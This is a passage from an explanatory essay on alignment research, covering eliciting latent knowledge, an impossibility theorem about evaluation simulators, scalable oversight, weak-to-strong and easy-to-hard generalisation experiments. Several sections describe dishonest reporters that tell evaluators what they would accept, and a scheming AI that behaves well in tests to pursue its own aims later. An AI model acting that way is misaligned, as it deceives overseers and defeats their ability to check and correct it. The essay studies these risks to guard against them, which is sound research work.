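Another approach is to penalise computing time. A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to reason through a whole human picture of the scene to answer one question, so the penalty might favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues thought this was more promising than penalising complexity, but it works only if the training questions require difficult enough inferences. If the questions are easy, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, and translation will take more if the predictor is large enough.

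They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out the final video. An honest reporter can say there was a theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, whereas a simulator normally has to wait to see what people will be shown. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so a simulator can answer sooner than an honest reporter can.

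The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote their report, later ran a contest for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses one that uses the simulator's inability to distinguish worlds that look alike. An honest reporter's answers change with the predictor's hidden information even when the video stays the same, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter could use the hidden information as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video, and its answers would then vary as intended without being any more accurate.

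None of these counterexamples comes with an estimate of how often it would arise. Christiano and colleagues rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed, because they wanted a method that would work for AI of any strength. They also considered checking for consistency across many scenes. A dishonest reporter might need a great deal of computation to pass these checks, and they called their argument against them far from watertight.

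### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the objection in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net except that some variables are an agent's decisions and the score it earns. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and its decision is the answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the report doesn't record it. A variable is **observable** for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and **latent** otherwise. Sunshine is therefore latent for both the AI and the developers, who see the same reports, so the score the developers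 give cannot depend on it directly. The AI may still be better than the developers at inferring it from the measurements.

The developers can train the AI on some distributions, meaning patterns of weather, but not on all of them. In one place the temperature might average 10°C, for example, and in a hotter country 20°C. Two definitions matter for the theorem:

- An agent is **robustly capable** on a set of distributions if, on each of them, it answers in the way that earns the highest expected score. Suppose that the score depends on the real wind speed, and that the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable agent then stops repeating "no wind" and makes the best estimate it can from the other measurements.
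- An answer y to a question about a variable Y is **honest** if the agent considers no other value more probable, given what it observes. In symbols, Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′, where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world.

An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest when he follows their signal, even when they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers and true answers are the same for an agent with enough capability and information. Under those conditions, correct grading rewards honesty during training.

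They next add an evaluator, who gives one point if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and no points otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, which is like a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. Suppose the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an agent has to copy the mistakes to earn the highest score. A real model that falls short of the highest score might not copy them.

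The impossibility theorem covers the case in which every training label is right. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on another distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

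1. Consider two scoring rules. Rule U gives a point for the most probable value of Y, given what the agent observes. Rule V gives a point for matching the evaluator.
2. On the training distributions the evaluator's answer is always the most probable one, so the same answers are best under both rules.
3. Some agent gives the best answers under V on every distribution. By step 2 it is also robustly capable under U on the training distributions, so training may produce it.
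4. On the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, this agent repeats them. It gets no point under U for those answers, and an honest agent would.

In the weather example, suppose the developers grade answers about sunshine by assuming that warm, dry days are sunny, and all their training reports come from a region where this is true. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would both get perfect scores in training. The developers then use the AI in a region where dust often hides the sun on warm, dry days. The AI may be able to infer from the wind that the air is dusty. If so, an honest agent would answer that the sun wasn't shining, while an evaluation simulator would answer that it was.

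### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out certainty that training will avoid producing an evaluation simulator, but it does not establish how likely one is. It would hold whether training produced one nearly every time or once in a million runs.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which optimists deny. They think that training is biased towards simple rules and that honest answering is one of them. Such a bias is not enough to avoid the theorem, because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know. The developers would also need good evidence that the bias exists and is strong enough to exclude the simulator.

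An optimist can fairly point out that the same reasoning applies to skills nobody worries about. Suppose developers train a network to add numbers of up to ten digits. The rule "add correctly up to ten digits, and answer zero after that" fits the training data, so no set of such examples can guarantee that the network will add longer numbers correctly. People don't conclude that training cannot teach addition. An opponent would answer that the rule about zero is contrived, while predicting what people would accept is not. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it applies regardless of how natural or complicated a rule is.

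Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Their model therefore requires no translation, and the result does not rely on the argument that translation may become too long. This makes the theorem more impressive in one respect, since the simulator remains possible even when honesty requires no translation. But the theorem also adds no support to the other reasons for expecting training to produce the simulator.

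The theorem also does not cover methods that look inside the model, because it concerns feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. An honest agent and a simulator behave identically on the training questions, but they arrive at their answers differently. A method that could detect this difference, perhaps with probes, would provide information that the labels lack. Friedl and colleagues leave this kind of feedback to future work.

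Optimists therefore reply that the method can fail but that nobody has shown it usually will. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy scenes would answer honestly about hard ones, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some solution to ELK works even in the worst case. By the end of their report, he and his colleagues were no longer sure that the problem contained any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to many technical ones.

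A lean towards honesty would also make some wrong labels tolerable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that if 10,000 examples could train an honest reporter, trainers could accept any error rate well below one in 10,000. If training needed a billion examples, the error rate might have to be as low as one in a billion. Trainers would not have to check every label that carefully, because a few labels that decide between honesty and simulation should have an unusually large influence on the model's answers where the two differ. An algorithm might be able to find those labels so that people could recheck or discard them.

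In the illustration with 1,000 questions, finding and removing 17 of the 20 wrong labels would leave the simulator with an advantage of about 17 bits, so an honest answerer that was 20 bits simpler would win. However, the labels that help a simulator are the ones people get wrong in predictable ways, and the same people may well make the same mistakes when they check again.

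## The case for using it as one tested part of oversight

People who repeat their own mistakes when they recheck labels may do better with help. **Scalable oversight** usually means methods that help people judge work they could not judge on their own. For example, an AI critic might point out flaws in an answer, or two AIs might debate it in front of a human judge. Some researchers want to combine these methods with training on checkable questions, and to measure how far good behaviour carries over before anyone relies on it. On this middle view, the transfer may well be real and useful, but nobody should rely on it alone.

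### What each method supplies

Scalable oversight improves the labels, while generalisation methods improve what a model learns from labels that still contain mistakes. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), treats them as two approaches to the same problem and thinks researchers should mix them freely. (Not everyone accepts the division. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* (2025) points out that if scalable oversight means any method for supervising superhuman models, weak-to-strong experiments are a way of studying it.)

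Scalable oversight relies on evaluation being easier than generation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who was at OpenAI in 2023, gives the example of a large program. A person may fail to find a bug in it but can confirm one once an AI critic names the faulty line and an input that triggers it.

Leike also describes a way to test whether a critic helps. A person or another AI adds a subtle flaw to a real chatbot answer. Each evaluator sees either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and some evaluators also get a critic. Researchers then count how many of the planted flaws each group finds. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. An audience member objected that a critic might detect the tampering rather than the flaw, and Leike agreed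 that this could be hard to rule out.

A critic stops helping when people can't check its criticism either. Proving that a program has a bug may take a test case so complicated that somebody needs a second assistant to check it. Leike said that developers who stack assistants like this soon stop knowing when to trust them. A generalisation method can still be used at that point because it doesn't need a person to verify every answer. But it provides no check on a particular answer, and better labels also don't rule out a human simulator.

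### Two combinations, step by step

Leike listed eight combinations in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). The simplest starts with AI-assisted labels and then applies a generalisation method:

1. People compare pairs of answers, with an AI assistant to point out problems in each. In the French case, the assistant might remark that "pleased" is an odd mood for someone looking at a broken window.
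2. Developers collect these preferences into a training set. It should contain fewer mistakes than unaided people would make, but it will still contain some.
3. They train their strongest model on this set to predict which answers are better, using whichever method has worked best at getting past faulty labels. The result is a reward model.
4. They use the reward model's scores to train the AI that will do the work.

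Radhakrishnan suggests that the people in step 1 also record how confident they are. Developers could then train only on the confident comparisons, or use them all and add a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions. But people are probably most confident about the easy comparisons, so dropping the doubtful ones would make the training questions less like the hard questions. Dropping them also wouldn't remove confident mistakes, such as those of an English speaker who trusts the dictionary on "C'est du joli !"

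Step 4 carries its own risk, because a reward model may be right about most ordinary answers but wrong about a few strange ones. Training pushes the AI towards whatever scores well, including strange answers that the reward model overrates. Leike wrote that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained this way would stand up to that pressure.

Another of his combinations uses one method to check the other. Developers train their best model with scalable oversight. Separately, they apply a generalisation method to human labels to get a reward model, which they use only to grade the first model's answers, not for training. If it gives a low grade to an answer that the assisted evaluators liked, people know to examine that answer. Developers can also swap the roles by training a model with a reward model built by generalisation, then checking whether people can find faults in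 the trained model's behaviour with its help.

Such a check is more useful the less the two methods' mistakes overlap. Suppose each method misses 10% of bad answers. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad answers get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% still get through. Much overlap seems likely, because both methods start from human judgement and developers might build both on the same underlying model.

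Leike did not want to rely on generalisation alone where nobody can check the answers. He called that a "leap of faith", and added that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking it. He preferred to add consistency checks, as Christiano had suggested for answers about tone. These test whether the model's answer to a whole problem fits its answers to the parts, and whether its probabilities add up. A model fails if it gives 70% to "annoyed" and 50% to "pleased" when only one can be true. With each added check, a model would need more ability to lie and still pass them all, and Leike hoped to require more than the best models have.

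It is reasonable to hope that consistency checks will catch a model that has to invent its lies. They are less likely to catch a human simulator, because it can take its answers from a sensible person's picture of the world, which is already fairly consistent. Leike's list also includes comparing the model's claims with what researchers find inside it, which looks like the better check for a human simulator.

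Leike wanted methods for models with up to four orders of magnitude more effective training compute than human-level ones, or about 10,000 times as much. He described that figure as an educated guess with sizeable error bars. He estimated that simple weak-to-strong generalisation might cover one order of magnitude, and that evaluation being easier than generation might cover another one or two. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two.

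In January 2026, he was less positive about the oversight half. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks (difficult tasks with no clear standard for a good answer) and had made little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had nothing to improve. If he is right, the fuzzy tasks where researchers can measure progress may be a poor guide to the ones they care about.

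### Nearby questions or accurate labels

The trainers still have to decide how much accuracy in the labels to give up for questions closer to the intended use.

Radhakrishnan would prefer to train an AI for safety research on a different subject that is just as hard but better understood. His example is the design of secure cryptographic protocols, which may be no easier than AI safety, but which people have worked on more. The AI would then have to carry its behaviour from one subject to another, but not from easy problems to hard ones. He thinks people often picture the AI learning from weak human supervision in safety research itself, then generalising to harder safety problems. He expects the jump between subjects to be easier, though far from guaranteed. He would not say the same of a jump from cryptography to population ethics.

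In February 2026, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gave another reason to accept training tasks that differ somewhat from the real ones. If the training tasks look just like the real ones and the graders reward bad behaviour, the AI is likely to learn to behave the same way in real use. Accurately graded tasks that are less like the real ones avoid teaching it that. Training on them can still go wrong, because the AI may develop a lasting preference for something that merely correlated with success in training, such as having many options open.

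Suppose trainers want a model that can judge whether a new AI system is safe. They could train it on old safety arguments, which experts label correctly 80% of the time, or on cryptographic protocols, with labels that are 99% correct. Say the model trained on safety arguments overcomes some of the wrong labels and reaches 84% accuracy on similar questions, then loses 2 points on new systems. The model trained on cryptography reaches 97% on cryptography. Whether it judges new systems better depends on how much accuracy it loses when it moves from cryptography to AI safety.

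| Points lost in moving from cryptography | Trained on safety arguments | Trained on cryptography | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% | Cryptography |
| 25 | 82% | 72% | Safety arguments |

The two are level when the model loses 97 − 82 = 15 points in the move from cryptography. Suppose AI critics improve the labels on the safety arguments, so that the model trained on them reaches 92%, and then 90% on new systems. Training on cryptography is then better only if the model loses less than 7 points in the move. Better oversight therefore makes nearby questions more attractive, which is a practical reason to work on the two methods together.

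A model with 82% accuracy could be worse than one with 80% if its mistakes are harder to notice. The nearby labels contain the mistakes experts make, so a model trained on them may fail exactly where experts won't notice. A model that transfers badly from cryptography may fail in more obvious ways.

Questions can differ from the training set in several ways, so calling them "further away" is also too crude. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the network is trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork is ordinary except that it has more tines than any fork the network has seen. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several ways at once. The paper suggests widening the training set, both in the kinds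 of decision it contains and in incidental details such as context and length. For the safety judge, this might mean adding accurately graded questions from several other fields so that the target questions lie between familiar examples, though nobody knows how much this would help.

### Plotting behaviour against oversight

In practice, trainers can't look up how many points a model will lose when it moves from questions people can check to questions they can't. Redwood Research's proposals are largely about estimating this loss. They are meant for an extreme setting in which people hand over to AIs nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. People couldn't check most of this work, so they would need evidence beforehand that the AIs' good behaviour extends to it.

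Redwood Research suggests deliberately varying the quality of oversight in training and the length of the tasks. The ideal result would be a graph with four quantities: how well the AI behaves on tasks of difficulty X to check and duration Y, after training with oversight of quality Z on tasks of duration W. To get one slice of it, developers could train several copies of a model in the same way except for the graders' time, and test every copy on tasks that experts have graded at great expense. With invented scores for two training methods, the slice might look like this:

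| Graders' time per answer in training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 86% | 62% |
| One hour | 87% | 73% |
| One day | 87% | 82% |

The two methods differ by five points in the bottom row. On the target questions, though, a day of checking may reveal as little as ten minutes does here, so B's score there could be nearer 62% than 82%. Method A looks safer because its results hardly depend on what the graders could catch. Redwood Research wants methods whose scores stay this steady, but doubts that real measurements will show such a clear pattern.

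A flat line is evidence that the model is not imitating its graders, since an imitator's answers should change as the graders improve. It is not proof, because each point on the graph requires someone who can grade the test. The line could still bend just past the last point, on questions that fool even the best experts.

Length may be the easier quantity to extrapolate. Suppose AIs that work 50 times as fast as people will be left alone for five months. A one-month trial would cover about 50 months of human work, and we would only have to extrapolate by a factor of five. But someone would then have to grade about four years' worth of research, which may take many months or years in subjects where checking is nearly as slow as doing the work.

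### Rehearsals and a held-out test

This is why Redwood Research also proposes rehearsals in subjects that people know well. For example, physicists have done a great deal of string theory, so they could judge whether an AI starting from an early point in the field makes sensible progress. Developers would have to keep the known results out of the AI's training data, as in Clymer's tests. Unpublished research could also supply tests. Redwood Research mentions two organisations, MIRI and CLR, whose unpublished work may resemble the research that is hardest to check. Radhakrishnan points out that developers can run such tests on the AIs they plan to use, so they don't have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

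Redwood Research imagines an AI that has never been trained directly to make accurate forecasts. The developers give it a large amount of computing power and ask it to forecast as well as it can. To do this well, the AI would work out how to train a copy of itself to forecast, weigh several approaches and combine the results sensibly. Its forecasting score would then reflect a strategy that people could not easily have judged directly.

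Testing the AI on forecasts is much less useful if forecasting is also part of its training. The AI might have learned a way of making forecasts that it uses nowhere else, so a high score would be evidence of forecasting skill more than of a general habit of trying to get things right. Developers could get further evidence by doing the reverse, training on forecasts and testing on something very different. They might also train on forecasts in the last training run, but they could then no longer use forecasts for this test.

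### What the proposals leave open

Redwood Research's post mostly sets scheming aside. A scheming AI behaves well during tests so that it can pursue its own aims later, and it could do well in every rehearsal described above. The post makes the large assumptions that developers have dealt with scheming by other means and that the AI doesn't behave differently simply because it notices it is in a test. Radhakrishnan has the same worry about tests in cryptography.

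Redwood Research also expects developers to overfit, that is, to keep adjusting their methods until they score well on the tests without improving the model's behaviour. It recommends preferring methods there is some reason to believe in, keeping a second set of tests that differ from the first, and choosing a method under cheap oversight, then checking how far its score falls under expensive oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI agents recovered 97% of the gap on a weak-to-strong task, compared with 23% for human researchers, but according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production. Overfitting is one possible explanation, and the very small models used in the original experiment are another.

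Subjects in which people are confused or disagree are harder still. An AI might do the equivalent of 30 years of work on such a subject and make much less progress than people would have made in that time. Redwood Research thinks that studying generalisation offers several ways around this, but says it doesn't "currently have great specific proposals." It finds some reassurance in the fact that people also learn mostly from feedback on their behaviour and are often confused, yet the best of them still seem to make progress.

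*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about an indirect route. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, so they could automate that part of safety research first and use it to test AIs on the conceptual part. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this can fail even if the AIs aren't scheming. The research may contain undetected systematic errors, and even correct results can be combined into a far too confident safety assessment.

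Redwood Research expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it, because it needs a lot of human judgement that AIs can't yet replace. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How do we more safely defer to AIs* asked why people couldn't do much of the work in advance, for example by building carefully graded test sets now. Some of this work, such as collecting unpublished research and having experts grade long projects, doesn't seem to require the future AI.

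## Whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones

Researchers can test part of the dispute on questions with known answers. They train a model on easy questions only, test it on hard ones, and compare it with a copy trained on hard questions. If the optimists are right, the two should score about the same.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with four sets of questions. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools. They took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems. Most of the results come from Llama-2, a family of open models with 7 to 70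 billion parameters.

People can mean different things by a hard question, so Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Six were the school grade a question is meant for, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it requires, the number of steps in its solution, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh was how slowly smaller models become confident of the right answer as they see more training examples.

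They also trained the models in three ways. For in-context learning, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the weights fixed. The other two methods used 160 examples, either to fit a linear probe to the model's activations or to fine-tune the model with QLoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

Hase, in *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, gives one comparison. The model answered 83.1% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 89.7% after easy examples and 89.9% after hard ones. The share of the gap recovered is

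(89.7 − 83.1) / (89.9 − 83.1) = 6.6 / 6.8 = 97%.

The main results are for the largest Llama-2 model with in-context learning. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Question set | Easy training questions | Hard test questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Rated 1 out of 3 | Rated 3 out of 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 100% ± 20 |
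| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues summarise this as recovering 70% to 100% of the gap. The evidence is good for school science and much weaker for the rest. The StrategyQA interval runs from below zero to well above 100%, and neither that result nor the MMLU result is statistically significant by the usual standard (p is about 0.08 for both). The intervals are wide partly because there were few hard test questions (only 333 for GSM8k) and partly because the gap is often small.

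The baseline for GSM8k also makes the result hard to interpret. The model solved 4.8% of the whole set with no examples and 56.2% with eight examples of mixed difficulty. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning how to set out a solution, which easy examples can teach as well as hard ones can.

Training helped less when the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions was larger. On college-level test questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, and training on third-grade examples, meant for children of about eight, still recovered 57%. The share recovered on MMLU stayed near 100% for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the method did not get worse as models grew within this range.

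### When easy labels are the better buy

If easy examples work nearly as well as hard ones, trainers may do better with easy ones because the same budget can buy more of them. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, so the money for 20 hard labels would buy 40 easy ones. They trained linear probes on easy and hard sets of equal cost and tested them on hard questions. The probe trained on easy questions did better more often than not.

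They then assumed that labellers make twice as many mistakes on hard questions. On MMLU, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on college questions than training on college questions with 20% wrong. Both ratios are plausible, since their MMLU sample has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, and experts score about 90% on MMLU but at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

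This result supports choosing questions with accurate labels over questions closer to the hard ones, at least when the subject stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the predictable mistakes that worry the method's opponents, because the experimenters set an error rate instead of collecting the mistakes people make on hard questions.

### What ten easy examples can do

Ten questions for schoolchildren are unlikely to teach a model college chemistry. Hase told Filan that the examples probably activate skills the model picked up from its original training text. For example, they cue the model that the subject is biology and that it should answer as a college student would.

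Hase and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from a general push towards correct answers. They wrote prompts in the same format as the real ones, but with no science, only questions almost anyone can answer, such as the colour of a sunny sky. Hase estimated that these prompts accounted for about half of the improvement, though he called the measurement noisy. The other half presumably comes from examples in the right subject. The trainers in the French case could therefore expect some improvement from labels on any easy questions, and more from labels on easy questions about French.

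Hase told Filan that longer prompts and larger sets of easy questions kept improving the answers to hard ones, and that his team never had to stop the training early to avoid overfitting. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to rely on an internal representation of truth that does not depend on the difficulty of the question, which would explain why more training did no harm. The representation could be of truth itself or of something that usually goes with it.

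### Judging hard answers instead of producing them

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a less direct method on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers gave their models solutions only for levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems that people could state but not solve. They trained one model to write solutions and a second, the reward model, to judge them. Their best reward model scored each step as well as the final answer, and they then used it to judge attempts at the harder problems.

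The judge's scores can be used in a weighted vote, in which the first model attempts a problem many times and each attempt counts in proportion to its score. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, *y* varies inversely with the square root of *x*, *y* is 15 when *x* is 24, and the question is what *x* is when *y* is 3. The right answer is 600, but one of their models miscalculated a constant and answered 6.25. Suppose a model answers 6.25 in three attempts and 600 in two. A majority vote picks 6.25. If the judge detects the bad step and scores the wrong attempts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the right ones 0.7 and 0.8, the weighted vote picks 600 by 1.5 to 0.4.

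A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test covering all five difficulty levels when the judge was used to select from 1,024 attempts per problem. Models of the same size, also trained only on easy solutions, solved at most 46.0% by majority vote among 256 attempts. The judge's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems.

Sun and colleagues explain this by the familiar idea that evaluation is easier than generation. A hard solution is often a long chain of ordinary steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete three steps correctly 73% of the time (0.9³), but ten steps only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The steps need not be any harder to check, so a judge that learned from short solutions may still recognise a bad step in a long one, though it has more steps to check.

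The judge can only pick from what the first model produces. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on programming problems, training on introductory ones. On the hardest level, which had 100 competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each problem and produced at least one correct program for 8 of them. The judge chose a correct program for 3. With a single best attempt the model solved 1, so the judge's gain was only two problems.

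Sun and colleagues also used the judge for reinforcement learning, so that the model could train on hard problems without anyone needing to know the answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.8% to 34.0% on the 500 problems, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of the gain was on easy problems, where the score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems if, as the percentages imply, the test had about 262 hard ones. A model trained with a different algorithm on only easy problems got exactly the same scores. When hard problems were added to that training, its score on hard problems fell to 10.7%. The evidence is therefore stronger for using the judge to select among finished answers.

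### Training only on hard problems

In Sun and colleagues' most surprising result, reinforcement learning on easy problems improved a model's performance on hard ones, while the same training on hard problems, using their correct answers, made it worse. The model had already learned from easy solutions and solved 12.2% of hard problems. Rewarding it for each correct final answer raised this to 14.1% when the training problems were easy, but lowered it to 9.2% when they were hard and to 10.7% when they covered all levels.

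A likely reason is that a model failing seven times out of eight rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Some of the rewards it does earn will be for lucky answers with faulty reasoning. If so, the result depends on the strength of the model as much as on the questions, and a stronger model might benefit from hard problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite work by Pikus and colleagues from the same year in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples gave the largest gains.

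The models are now well out of date. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, begin with a model of only 4 billion parameters that solves 71.6% of the same 500 problems before they train it. Many of Sun and colleagues' hard problems are no longer hard for such a model.

### Carrying accuracy from one subject to another

In these experiments the easy and hard questions come from the same subject. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained models to be accurate about one subject and tested them on another. The subjects were biographies, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. The researchers had a model write many short texts, split the texts into single claims, removed the claims that looked false and trained the model on what was left. They scored the results by checking the claims in new texts against Wikipedia.

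Training Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on biographies raised the share of correct claims in its plot summaries from 13.6% to 59.7%. Training it on plots instead raised the share to 70.9%, so biographies gave (59.7 − 13.6) / (70.9 − 13.6) = 80% of the improvement that plots gave. The plot summaries still contained about ten claims each, and the model refused to write only 2.5% of them, so the gain in accuracy looks real.

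Some of the other gains came with fewer and shorter answers. Training on plots raised accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 68.6%, but the model declined to write 44.5% of the biographies, up from 1.2%. Those it did write contained about 14 claims on average instead of 63. A model can become more accurate by leaving out everything it is unsure of, without revealing any more of what it knows. In one control, the researchers trained the model on biographies shortened without regard to which claims were true. Its accuracy on new biographies still rose to 53.4%, so brevity accounts for part of the effect. Transfer failed in one case, where training Llama-2 on medical terms did not make it better at plots.

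The same experiments suggest that cleaner labels are not always better. Mistral reached 76.6% on biographies after training on its own claims, filtered by a probe of its activations, but only 54.9% after training on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia text was more accurate but probably contained many facts the model didn't know. This fits the earlier evidence that training on new facts makes a model hallucinate more.

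### From tasks with an automatic check to tasks without one

Much recent reinforcement learning uses tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. This is large-scale training on checkable questions, though it is usually meant to improve reasoning. If the habit of answering correctly carried over, models trained this way should also give better answers on tasks that software can't grade.

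Yin and colleagues tested this with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same learning algorithm. They varied the source of the prompts and whether the reward came from an automatic check or from a reward model that had learned human preferences. These are some of the scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Open-ended chat |
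|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics carried over strongly to programming, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It did nothing for the graduate-level science questions, which come from GPQA. Both subjects have known answers, so these columns say something about correctness, and they suggest that transfer between subjects is uneven even when the same model gets the same training. (The GPQA set has fewer than 200 questions, so the difference between 43.4% and 49.0% is about eleven of them.)

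Training with the automatic check raised the score on open-ended chat from 4.3% to 29.9%, which is 45% of the improvement from training directly on chat (4.3% to 61.2%). A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, drawn from science, business and history, scored only 30.3%. This counts against the simple hope that training on enough checkable questions, from enough subjects, will improve answers to all other questions as much as training on them directly.

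The chat score is a poor measure of whether answers became more truthful, though. It records how often another language model preferred the answer to a reference answer, and nobody checked whether the preferred answers were true, so a convincing mistake could win. The reward model that did so well on chat also learned from human approval, so its success is compatible with the opponents' worry that training teaches a model to say what people would accept. And the 4.3% baseline comes from a model not trained for conversation, so some of the increase may come from learning to give a complete reply.

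Yin and colleagues' results do support the view that such training draws out existing abilities. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 prompts. The share of mathematics problems on which the model made reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so the improvement was not only in formatting. Models trained to imitate 5,000 written solutions or conversations scored lower in mathematics than the untrained model.

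Reinforcement learning also performed best in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026). After training on small problems, every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved the model's answers to larger ones. But when the researchers presented the same procedure in a different representation, the transfer was almost zero or negative. A two-stage training plan that they designed for transfer between representations did better. For the trainers in the French case, matching the form of the target questions may therefore matter more than matching their difficulty.

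Another approach is to change the unchecked task so that a program can grade it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) proposes turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, so that software only has to check whether the model picked the better answer. Somebody must still know which answer is better, so this extends automatic grading to tasks that people can judge but doesn't help with the target questions, which they can't.

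### What counts as a hard question

The results may conflict partly because researchers define "hard" differently. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that difficulty has no generally accepted definition. It also cites findings that models trained mostly on easy examples struggle on harder ones, and that well-timed hard examples help a good deal.

Hase and colleagues found that their seven measures of hardness agreed poorly, and Hase gave Filan two explanations. One is that questions can be hard in different ways, such as taking a lot of reasoning about common knowledge or a little reasoning about something obscure. The other is that teachers put easier and harder questions in the same exam to rank their students, so a question's grade level may not match its difficulty within the grade. Hase had hoped to find out which kinds of hardness make it easiest to generalize from easy questions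 to hard ones, but the datasets had too few measures in common.

Kordi and colleagues left human opinion out altogether. They collected the published results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and applied item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of test questions. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

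P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is two units harder, the chance falls to 12%. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each set of questions by difficulty into ten equal groups, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

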